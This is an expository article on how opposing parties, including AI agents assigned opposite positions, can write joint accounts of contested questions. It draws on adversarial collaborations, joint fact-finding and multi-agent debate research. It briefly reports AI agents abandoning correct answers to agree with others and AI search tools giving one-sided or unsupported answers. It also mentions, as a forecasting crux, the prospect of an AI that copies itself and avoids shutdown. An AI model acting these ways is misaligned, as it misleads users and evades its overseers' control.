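# Structured disagreement between AI agents as a way to write accounts of contested questions

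## What is a contested question, and what makes an account of it trustworthy?

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree about the facts, how to interpret them, values, or a mixture of these. Examples include whether towns should add fluoride to drinking water and whether artificial intelligence (AI) will leave large numbers of people without work. An author who writes an encyclopaedia entry or ministerial briefing on such a question alone may let a personal view into the text without noticing. One attempt at a remedy is a joint account, a single text by two or more authors who start from different positions. Scientists write such texts in adversarial collaborations, where opponents do research or write together. Parties to policy disputes do something similar in joint fact-finding, where they frame the factual questions, choose the experts and review the findings together.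 Several language models (the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots) can also write a joint account after arguing for different assigned positions.

### Facts, interpretations and values

Part of the fluoride dispute is the factual question of whether children who drink water with 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre, the recommended level in the United States, score lower on IQ tests than other children. *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) used historical records of fluoridation in Wisconsin and found no link between fluoridation and lower IQ in adolescence or poorer cognition in adult life. Utah and Florida had ended fluoridation after decisions that cited studies suggesting there was a link.

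A dispute can also be about interpretation, when people accept the same studies but read them differently. In *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025) pooled 74 studies and found that higher fluoride exposure was associated with lower IQ. When they looked only at exposures below 1.5 milligrams per litre, the association disappeared for fluoride measured in water but remained for fluoride measured in urine. When they further limited the analysis to studies with a low risk of bias, it remained for both. Two readers can therefore get all the numbers right and still reach opposite conclusions about low doses, if one trusts all the water studies and the other trusts only those with a low risk of bias.

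People can also disagree about values. Suppose everyone agreed that fluoridation prevents a good deal of tooth decay and lowers a few children's IQ by a point or two. They could still disagree about whether a council may impose that trade-off on residents who cannot easily opt out, and no further study of IQ would settle that disagreement.

Most public controversies seem to mix the three. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks of AI. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. (Roughly, a forecast is a factual claim that nobody can check yet, while causal beliefs and definitions govern how people interpret the facts.) They compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate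 jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread or concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself without deliberate policy, which are causal questions that evidence could in principle settle. They also disagree about whether the change is desirable on balance and whether it calls for urgent action, and Koçak and colleagues expect that only negotiation will help with these disagreements.

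Across the whole jobs debate, forecasts made up 47.8 per cent of the root disagreements, meaning those that do not follow from another disagreement. Current facts made up 7.5 per cent and values 6.7 per cent. In the debate about AI companions, values made up about a third. Three debates on one podcast cannot show what public controversies are like in general, but it is hard to think of a current one that is purely factual. Values are also easy to miss because speakers often leave them unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises from the rest of the argument.

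An account of such a dispute needs to identify its cruxes, the specific disputed points whose settlement would change at least one side's conclusion. Whether displacement corrects itself is a plausible crux for Altman and Dalio, because if Dalio came to believe that it does, he would have much less reason to call for an emergency plan. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a way to find cruxes with a language model. The model scripts a debate between two forecasters, one who thinks an event is fairly likely and one who thinks it is unlikely, and each exchange must be more specific than the last. After three or four exchanges, the model restates the real sources of disagreement as neutral questions, each with two contradictory answers.

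### Five tests of an account

An account of a contested question is trustworthy to the extent that its claims are true and traceable to sources, its confidence is calibrated, and it covers both the serious positions and what remains in dispute.

A trustworthy account needs more than true statements, because an author can mislead by choosing which facts to include. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) deals with this problem in AI systems that answer from documents they have retrieved. If the documents favor one side, an answer can be faithful to them in every sentence and still be one-sided. As part of a remedy, the paper proposes warning the model that its documents may be one-sided, and that a document's length or strong language is no reason to accept its conclusion.

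Deciding which positions are serious enough to cover can be difficult. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable starting point, which is to ask why the sources conflict. Some sources say that fasting helps people with diabetes and others advise against it. This is a conflict of opinions or research findings, so the answer should summarise both sides neutrally. Sources also give two dates for the start of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but one of them is wrong, and the answer should ignore it. Where a source is out of date, the answer should follow the newer one. On a contested question, however, the parties may disagree about which kind of conflict they are in.

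Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed vocabulary for stating probabilities. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) reserves "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90. An author whose "very likely" statements turn out right only six times in ten is overconfident. Needless hedging is also poor calibration, and the note allows authors to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

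Under the same note, authors should give a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing the evidence and how far it agrees. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that when AI systems write research reports, every key claim should likewise link to the specific evidence for it, and contradictions in the evidence should stay visible. A list of references is not enough, because a cited source may not exist, or may exist but fail to support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two failures and describes a benchmark on which citations supported their claims 78 per cent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search.

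*Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, published in July 2025, is a good model for reporting what remains in dispute, because it shows readers what is still unknown and what kind of study would help. It reports that at fluoride concentrations of 0.7 to 1.4 milligrams per litre, two reliable studies that followed children over time suggest an association with lower IQ and two suggest no association. The assessment calls this evidence inconsistent. It adds that the apparent loss of one to four IQ points might be misleading, because parents' education affects children's IQ and may differ between the regions compared.

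AI systems working alone have failed several of these tests. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to public AI search and research tools in August 2025. It counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either a statement in favour or a statement against, so a single sentence for the other side was enough to pass. GPT-5's deep research mode still gave one-sided answers to 54.7 per cent of the questions, and Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper to 94.8 per cent. Across all 303 questions in the full set, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's research mode. However, the tools are more than a year old, a language model did the marking (and agreed only moderately with human markers about support), and some of the questions were leading, such as one asking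 why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The one-sidedness measure also penalises an answer for leaving out a view that has no evidence behind it.

That last flaw points to a conflict between coverage and calibration, which Wikipedia has resolved differently at different times. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of the encyclopaedia, drafted a neutrality policy in January 2002 under which an article must not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Under the present policy, editors are expected to represent views "fairly, proportionately". The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children, but found too little data to judge the 0.7 milligrams that American towns aim for. If critics dispute the conclusion about high exposure, an article under the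 2002 rule has to present both sides without telling readers which one the evidence favours.

Under the proportional rule, an article can state which view it favors. But an editor has to decide how much weight each view deserves, and a bad decision can give too little space to a minority view that later turns out to be right. Proportion still seems the better rule where the evidence clearly favors one view, provided the editor explains how they chose the weights, so that readers who disagree can see where to object.

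### Agents, assigned positions and judges

An agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions, and sometimes with its own evidence and tools. Suppose an experimenter starts two copies of one model and instructs one to argue that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams is safe, and the other to argue that it puts children's IQ at risk. Each of these views is an assigned position, which the copy is instructed to hold whatever the model's default answer is. The default answer is the one the model gives when someone asks it the question without assigning it a position. It may match one of the two assigned positions or neither.

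In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's arguments and reply over several rounds. In some designs, the agents then agree on an answer or vote on one. In others, a person or model acts as a judge who reads the exchange and decides between the agents.

Researchers use the word "debate" loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition. One early paper has the agents arrive at a common answer, another does not require them to agree, and a third puts a judge in charge. Motger and colleagues count a method as debate only if at least two AI agents work on the same task and can put opposing arguments over several rounds, which rules out a model that only criticises its own draft. Any debate design involves about a dozen separate choices, so two experiments with "multi-agent debate" in the title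 may have tested quite different procedures.

### False compromise and false balance

Authors who have to agree on a text can make two errors that are easy to confuse. One is false compromise, where they agree on a statement that the evidence does not support by choosing a midpoint between their views, dropping facts or silencing dissent. The other is false balance, where they present two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

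To illustrate the difference, suppose a factory has spilled solvent into a river. The company says 10 tonnes escaped and residents say 50, but the factory's own meter recorded 48. Of twenty studies, nineteen found that the solvent kills fish at the concentration now in the river, and one found no effect.

| | Faulty wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| False compromise | "The factory released about 30 tonnes of solvent." | "The factory's meter recorded 48 tonnes. The company says 10 but has produced no measurement to support that figure." |
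| False balance | "Some studies find that the solvent kills fish, while others find no effect." | "Nineteen of twenty studies found that the solvent kills fish at this concentration. One found no effect." |

Nobody in the dispute believed the figure was 30 tonnes. It exists only because two parties had to sign the same sentence, and it hides their disagreement. A compromise is false when the evidence is against it, so the middle figure would have been correct if the meter had read 30. The faulty sentence about fish shows the disagreement but misstates its proportions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to the decent journalistic habit of giving both sides a hearing. The habit suits opinions but goes wrong when journalists apply it to facts that anyone can check.

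A false compromise can also be a statement so vague that both sides accept it. The company and the residents could both sign "The factory released some solvent", which is true but tells the reader almost nothing. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn climate authors against findings so general that they lose their substance. Teams of AI agents can compromise too. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), agents blended the members' views even when the researchers had told them which member was the expert.

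### The hope and the worry

The case for setting AI agents against one another starts from the finding that language models often correct an error that comes from outside but leave the same error in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot at 64.5 per cent on average, and at 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models tested. If a model misses errors in its own draft that it would catch in another's, an opponent who reads the draft should find errors that a single author misses. An opponent with an assigned position also has a reason to look for evidence that the first author left out. There may be simpler ways to reduce the blind spot. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" to the model's output cut it by 89.3 per cent.

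The agents may agree because their training made them agreeable. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) argues that this training penalises confrontation and dissent. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy. Most early work on it studied models that flatter their users, but in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define a version between agents, in which one agrees excessively with another and puts harmony ahead of its task. In their example, a debater gives up the right answer to match another agent's wrong one. They use "disagreement collapse" for debates in which at least one agent starts with the right answer, the others disagree, and the group does not settle on that answer.

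Human committees have a similar weakness. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each member write down a personal estimate of the uncertainty before discussion begins. An experimenter can easily take the same precaution with agents by saving each agent's first answer before it reads the others'.

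## What happens when people write with their opponents?

Scientists who do research with their opponents also write down their views before they start. They use adversarial collaboration instead of the usual exchange in journals, where one side publishes a critique, the other replies and the first writes a rejoinder. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* recounts that Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who named the method, had taken part in such exchanges and complained that "hardly anyone ever admits an error" in them.

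### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, drew up a protocol after trying the method themselves. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The two sides state their claims precisely enough to see where they differ.
2. Each side names a result that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would explain results that it does not expect.
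3. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter records the predictions, settles disagreements about design and keeps control of the data.
4. They design a first study together and accept beforehand that it will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
5. They publish one article with everyone as an author. Where they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, and the arbiter holds both to an agreed length.

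The second step is the hard one. *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) reports that Cory Clark, who leads a University of Pennsylvania project that sets up such collaborations, wants everyone to agree in advance to modify their view "at least slightly" if the result goes against it. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone.

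The separate discussions in the last step may matter most for making the text trustworthy, because an author who can publish a dissent has less reason to sign a compromise that nobody believes.

### Goals, and a woman called Linda

The first published case in psychology seems to be a dispute from the 1980s about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found no substantial difference between helping to set a goal and being given one by an experimenter. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how they worked to resolve this in 1988, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Erez and Latham each reviewed the other's studies, and then all three listed every difference in procedure that might explain the conflict.

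They came up with five differences between their experiments. Latham thought Erez's tasks were less important to the people doing them. Erez used discussions in groups of five or six, while Latham's participants talked to one supervisor or experimenter. Erez first asked half of the participants to set their own goals, and may have annoyed them by then replacing those goals. Erez worked in Israel and Latham in North America. Their instructions, which journal articles do not always give in full, also differed. Latham's experimenters thanked people, explained who had commissioned the work and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's experimenters named a score and a time limit.

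Latham and Erez designed four experiments to test these explanations and a few they thought of later. The instructions accounted for most of the conflict. When the experimenter "sold" people a goal instead of only telling them what it was, an assigned goal worked as well as one they had helped to set. Most of the other differences either had little effect or changed people's commitment to the goal without changing their performance. So the earlier experiments on both sides could be sound, and the mistake was generalising from them. Latham and Erez probably had little reason to think of their own manner of speaking as a variable until an opponent went through their procedures. In the article, the three also acknowledged mistakes that experimenters had made along the way, and each added a separate commentary at the end because some disagreement remained.

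In 2001, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman believed they had invented the method. Locke wrote to tell them they had not, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later.

Their own dispute was about a puzzle in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

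Ralph Hertwig suspected that people gave a higher number for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers" because of how they read the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means that everyone in either group was invited, and anyone who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way is right to give a higher number. Hertwig had asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

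The two sides settled on the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as "either or". Hertwig expected this wording to eliminate the error, and Kahneman expected the error to remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each group of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, in some cases alongside unrelated "filler" descriptions such as "high school teachers".

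| Average estimate, out of 100 | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Described with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Described with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's prediction. The agreement allowed each side one extra experiment, and Hertwig used his to test people without the filler. The error disappeared with "and are", as Hertwig had predicted, and Kahneman admitted that he was completely surprised. Kahneman then used his extra experiment to add more fillers, and the error came back. With the clearer phrase, then, people seem to make the mistake when they compare several descriptions but not when they judge one alone. None of the three had foreseen this, and they would not have found it if they had stopped after the first experiment.

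Kahneman and Hertwig never agreed on whether the ambiguity of the word "and" explained the conjunction error. Kahneman wrote that their first and third experiments had conclusively rejected this explanation, which was Hertwig's. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in those experiments than he had expected, but thought it too early to say that it played no part. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error again for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, though a companion story about a man called James did not produce the error. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Kahneman's reading has held up better on this narrow question. If the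 two had been forced to write a single conclusion in 2001, they would have had to leave out either Kahneman's confidence or Hertwig's doubt.

### What the adversaries say afterwards

Both of those collaborations ended with narrower claims, and neither side conceded. This seems typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects and asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Few gave up their original theory, but many said they now knew when their own account held and when their opponent's did.

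None of the scholars who responded said that the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Scholars whose collaborations had gone well for them may have been more willing to respond, or people may still read results in their own favour after agreeing to a fair test. Isch and colleagues mention both explanations but cannot distinguish between them.

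The sample is biased in favor of the method. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, including one whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but no one from an abandoned project answered. Of the 29 people who did answer, 27 would do it again (nine of them only under particular conditions). Most thought the work better than their other publications, and none thought it worse. These positive findings are hard to interpret, both because of who answered and because the scholars were judging their own work.

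The three arbiters in the sample could see which choices each team would have made if left alone, and how those choices would have led to confident papers that contradicted each other. They saw that teams working with an opponent designed more careful methods and drew more restrained conclusions. Restrained conclusions can be more informative, though two authors can also be restrained because they have agreed to say little. Clark told Berger about a collaboration on whether people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. The first study found that people noticed the quality of unwelcome information as well as that of neutral information, but rated the unwelcome information lower overall. That claim is more modest than the one either camp started with, and it tells a reader more.

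### A dispute without an experiment

Psychologists who disagree about the Linda problem can get an answer within a term by questioning a few hundred students, but many contested questions can't be settled this way. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried adversarial collaboration on one such question: whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

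For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and 11 "sceptics". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants put in a median of 31. They argued on an online forum, and every fortnight each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes.

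| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to events outside the project, as governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts, not counting a sixth whose forecast rose only because the original contained a typing error. Four lowered theirs, but the group's average fell.

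In a survey at the end, each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the lack of movement. The groups also agreed about more than one might expect. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outdo humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

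The participants had to find questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their forecasts about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how good a crux each one was. They asked people how likely a "yes" was, and what they would then think about the risk of catastrophe. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. A coherent forecaster's present view has to be the average of the two possible future views, weighted by how likely each is:

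P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2 per cent and a "no" would raise it to 29.7. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least about this informative. By the institute's measure, such a question is only 5 to 10 per cent as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

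The same calculation limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. If someone puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, then to be consistent, they must think there is at most a one-in-ten chance that they will later put it above 1 per cent.

One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because several more years would have passed without the danger appearing. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction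 of around 5 per cent. The much-debated near-term economic effects of AI hardly mattered as a crux.

Most of the disagreement between the two groups came from their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. It is hard to see what measurement by 2030 could settle which starting point is better. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the journal version published two years after the project, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The word "limits" is fair if the aim was to bring forecasts together. But the project described the disagreement rather well, and a reader of a joint account may need that description more than a consensus.

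### Essays by two opponents

In 2018 and 2019 Scott Alexander ran contests on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in which two readers with opposite views wrote one essay together. He described the result as "a unified summary of the evidence and its implications". These essays are much closer to a joint account than a psychology experiment is, because the writers gather no new data. Many teams gave up. The first contest ended with four essays, and 22 of the 30 teams in the second dropped out before the deadline.

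In Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results*, the first year's authors describe how they worked. A frustrated former student and a teacher won with an essay on whether American schools serve advanced pupils well, after filling about 150 pages with notes and argument. They disagreed about how much a study mattered, but hardly ever about what it had found. The student had assumed that most gifted children are miserable at school, but gave up that belief after finding very little research to support it. The teacher came away thinking more about pupils who find a class too easy. According to Scott Alexander's summary of all four teams, nearly all the participants became a little more moderate, though hardly anyone changed their mind on the main question.

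Other teams reached agreement in ways that should worry anyone who plans to automate the process. Two authors who disagreed about whether Islam is compatible with liberal democracy ended up listing the democratic and undemocratic features of six countries. They advised others to "split the difference wherever possible" and favoured the least controversial wording. Alexander thought they had avoided the points their disagreement depended on and drifted to a related question that was easy to agree on.

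The vaccination essay came closer to false compromise. Its conclusions were mostly favourable to vaccines, and Alexander was at first delighted that an opponent of vaccination had apparently changed their mind. But the opponent had only conceded that they had not met the burden of proof, which both authors had agreed at the outset to place on the claim that vaccines cause autoimmune disease. The other author stopped defending compulsory vaccination because some countries manage without it. Alexander suspected, but wasn't sure, that one concession was made in exchange for the other. Someone who read only the essay could not have known that one of its authors still rejected part of it.

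That essay also had a less obvious weakness. The pro-vaccine author spent little time on the case for herd immunity because the opponent never challenged it, and some readers then found the essay thin there. Opponents check each other on what they dispute and may leave everything else unchecked. A reader's comment under Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners* (2020) gives another example. The essay that won the second contest, on whether eating less slows ageing, speculated that most people with a body mass index below 25 are malnourished. The whole healthy range lies below 25, but the two authors evidently didn't disagree about this claim.

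Alexander thought the factual questions had worked best in 2019, although a long essay on the ethics of eating meat came a very close second. An essay on circumcision concluded that the measurable benefits were small and the measurable harms uncertain, but most readers who cared about the question did so for ethical reasons that this calculation did not address. The essay on meat came out fairly favourable to vegetarianism, and voters wondered whether the meat-eater had been persuaded or had not tried very hard. Alexander could answer only because the meat-eater had posted a comment explaining what had changed their mind.

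Some disputes may not deserve a joint essay at all, because the format can create false balance even when everyone involved behaves well. Alexander pointed out that if a believer in Bigfoot and a disbeliever wrote an essay that came out 90 per cent against, most readers would finish it believing in Bigfoot more than they did before.

Wikipedia provides evidence on a much larger scale, though about a looser kind of collaboration. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science, and inferred editors' politics from how much they contributed to conservative and to liberal topics. Articles by politically balanced teams were of higher quality than those by one-sided teams, most clearly on political subjects. On the articles' discussion pages, the mixed teams argued for longer than teams of moderates,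 kept more to the substance and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. The editors chose what to edit, so articles that attract both sides may differ in other ways, and an article that is high-quality by an encyclopaedia's standards can still contain errors. Still, the Wikipedia editors show that opponents can produce good text without an arbiter if they have rules to appeal to.

### What made the difference

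None of these projects varied one factor while holding the rest constant, so comparisons between them are rough. New evidence seems to matter most for changing minds. Kahneman and Hertwig each conceded something specific after an experiment went against them. The forecasters were committed, had moderators and put in long hours, but they had no result to react to and barely changed their views. The evidence may be new only to the person considering it. The former student in the schools essay, for example, changed their mind because of studies that had been in print for years.

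Real conviction has more effect on what gets into the text. An author who believes a view will object to a slanted sentence that a half-hearted one would let through, and voters had this worry about the meat essay. It is unclear whether an AI agent playing a role would object in the same way. Conviction isn't enough for full coverage, though. Alexander noticed that some authors defended their own reasons well but left out the quite different reasons of other people on the same side.

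A scholar's reputation can help or hinder work with opponents. Isch and colleagues' respondents valued senior scholars because they have a stake in seeing their ideas fairly represented, and junior ones because they are less attached to any theory and can help resolve conflicts. But Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars who doubt their own theory stay away. Philip Tetlock, who works with Clark, told Berger that the method may struggle where the parties answer to political constituencies and demand more proof of one conclusion than of the other. Joint fact-finding developed around disputes like these.

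An arbiter mainly keeps the work fair and moving. Isch and colleagues questioned arbiters, some of whom had paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side in separate emails. One had analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. The contest essays had no arbiter, and the pro-vaccine author wished for one who could tell either side that it had lost on the evidence and that the text should say so.

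### Language models as organisers

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), gave some of the preparatory work to language models. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps of researchers had disagreed in the journal *PNAS* about whether people overestimate it even more when the minority in the display is also a minority in their own community.

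The models extracted and organised the competing claims, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments to test the claims. The researchers refined these drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

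The new data, rather than the models, could explain this. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no comparison with a collaboration run without AI. They suggest that a model can make it easier to start a collaboration, and that the parties may see it as an impartial observer. Both are plausible, and the first would matter a lot because so many human teams never finish. To test either, someone would have to randomly assign AI help to some disputes and not others, then count how many reach publication and measure how much the two sides change their views. The scientists in this study had also spent years on the question and could tell when a model had misstated their claim. A team made up only of AI agents would have no such person to correct the list of claims before the argument began.

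## How do parties to a policy dispute establish facts together?

In 1739, residents of central Philadelphia petitioned their legislators about tanneries dumping waste into Dock Creek, and the tanneries submitted their own petition. Benjamin Franklin, a local scientist, wrote articles about the danger to health, while the industry's experts argued that forcing the tanneries to move would disrupt trade. Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007), in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, retell the story because they think Americans still handle such disputes much the same way. Each side hires experts in order to win. Experts who interpret the same data differently cancel each other out, and whoever gains from delay can use the uncertainty to justify it.

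Joint fact-finding is meant to stop parties to a dispute from using whatever data suits them and discounting the rest. *Joint Fact-Finding*, a short guide from the MIT Science Impact Collaborative, which helped to develop the method, describes parties who commission one set of studies from experts they all trust. The method resembles adversarial collaboration, except that most participants are not scientists and a public body usually has to make a decision at the end.

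### From the first meeting to the decision

Karl and colleagues divide the process into six steps. *A User's Guide to Effective Joint Fact Finding* (Adler, 2014), a manual for practitioners, divides it into eight, in a similar order. A dispute in Maine shows how the process works and what can happen when the study doesn't settle the question.

In the early 1990s, people in four towns in the Androscoggin valley suspected that a paper mill was giving them cancer. The mill employed about 35 per cent of the local workforce. A television programme had called the area "Cancer Valley", but nobody had scientific evidence either way.

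**Convening the parties.** The public body that will make the decision normally calls the parties together. A neutral facilitator then interviews people to find out who has a stake, and each group picks its own representatives. In 1994, Maine's environmental department, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and residents set up a coalition with an EPA grant. After some confrontational early meetings, the EPA brought in facilitators, who identified eight groups to invite, including organised labour and health care providers. The members signed the ground rules with little discussion and had to revise them a year later. They added time-outs for people who dominated the meetings, and a "disagreements list" where they could record a disputed point and move on.

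The parties have to turn a general worry into a question that a study can answer. Some members wanted to know whether cancer was more common in the four towns than elsewhere in Maine, and others wanted to know what was causing it. They agreed on the first question, partly with the help of a member who had experience in epidemiology and represented groups that wanted to study causes. The facilitators concluded that a partisan expert can be as useful as a neutral one. Because the study would measure only how common cancer was, it could not show whether a mill had caused it.

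**Choosing methods and experts.** The parties weigh the cost of each method against what they would learn from it, and agree in advance how to handle conflicting data. They also have to agree on who does the work. The Maine group agreed on an epidemiologist only after incomplete disclosures had raised doubts about candidates' neutrality.

**Gathering and reviewing the evidence.** The experts check whether their conclusions change when they vary the assumptions, and compare the findings with published research. Karl and colleagues insist that the experts remain in the discussions afterwards to explain what the findings mean for policy, preferably without recommending a policy. In Maine, the members could not agree on what the epidemiologist's results meant. They asked other scientists to review the study, and the reviewers disagreed too.

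The facilitator often drafts a single text that sets out what is known and what is uncertain, and the parties then revise it. Consensus here means that an overwhelming majority accepts the text after everyone has had a chance to object. Nine of the ten members of Maine's technical subcommittee agreed on its report, and the tenth attached a letter explaining his concerns. The coalition's final report went to every household as a newsletter. It gave a range of interpretations where the members could not agree on wording.

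The parties then use the findings to negotiate what to do. The public body does not have to follow the group's recommendations, but it promises beforehand to explain why if it does not. In Maine, the process led to free health screening, subsidies for detecting radon in homes and efforts to reduce smoking, all of which would have been sensible whether or not the mill was to blame.

The coalition never found out whether there was a cancer cluster. Karl and colleagues still count the case as a success, because residents learned about the limits of the evidence and went on working together on public health. That is a generous standard for a fact-finding process. As an account of a contested question, however, the newsletter was right to print the competing interpretations. Its writers had every reason to look for a vague sentence they could all sign instead.

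### Flood control in San Jose

The parties to a dispute over the Guadalupe River in San Jose, California, got further. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the city, its redevelopment agency and the local water district were building flood defences downtown. In 1996, a conservation district gave notice that it would sue them under the Clean Water Act. It alleged that the plan to limit and monitor environmental damage lacked full approval and that the first measures broke the project's permit conditions. Two fishing organisations joined in, and all three said they would rather negotiate. In June 1997, the two sides formed a joint group.

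They first agreed on how they would judge any solution. It had to protect the city from floods at least as well as the existing plan, avoid harm to the river where possible, shade the water, and be affordable and legal. After that, they turned to the disputed facts, namely how each alternative would affect the river's temperature and the amount of water the channel could carry.

Some members were engineers and others knew mainly about policy, so the facilitator suggested a technical subcommittee, with experts nominated by the parties. The builders paid the facilitators and an environmental consultant, but they all answered to the whole group, and a contract required this of the facilitators.

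The subcommittee sorted the technical questions into those on which scientists agreed and those on which they disagreed or were unsure. It also drew up criteria for comparing the alternatives. It reported within seven months, and the full group used its criteria to choose a plan. In July 1998, the builders, the regulators and the environmental groups ratified a memorandum, and the plan went on to the usual environmental reviews. Another team was to monitor the river and adjust the plan.

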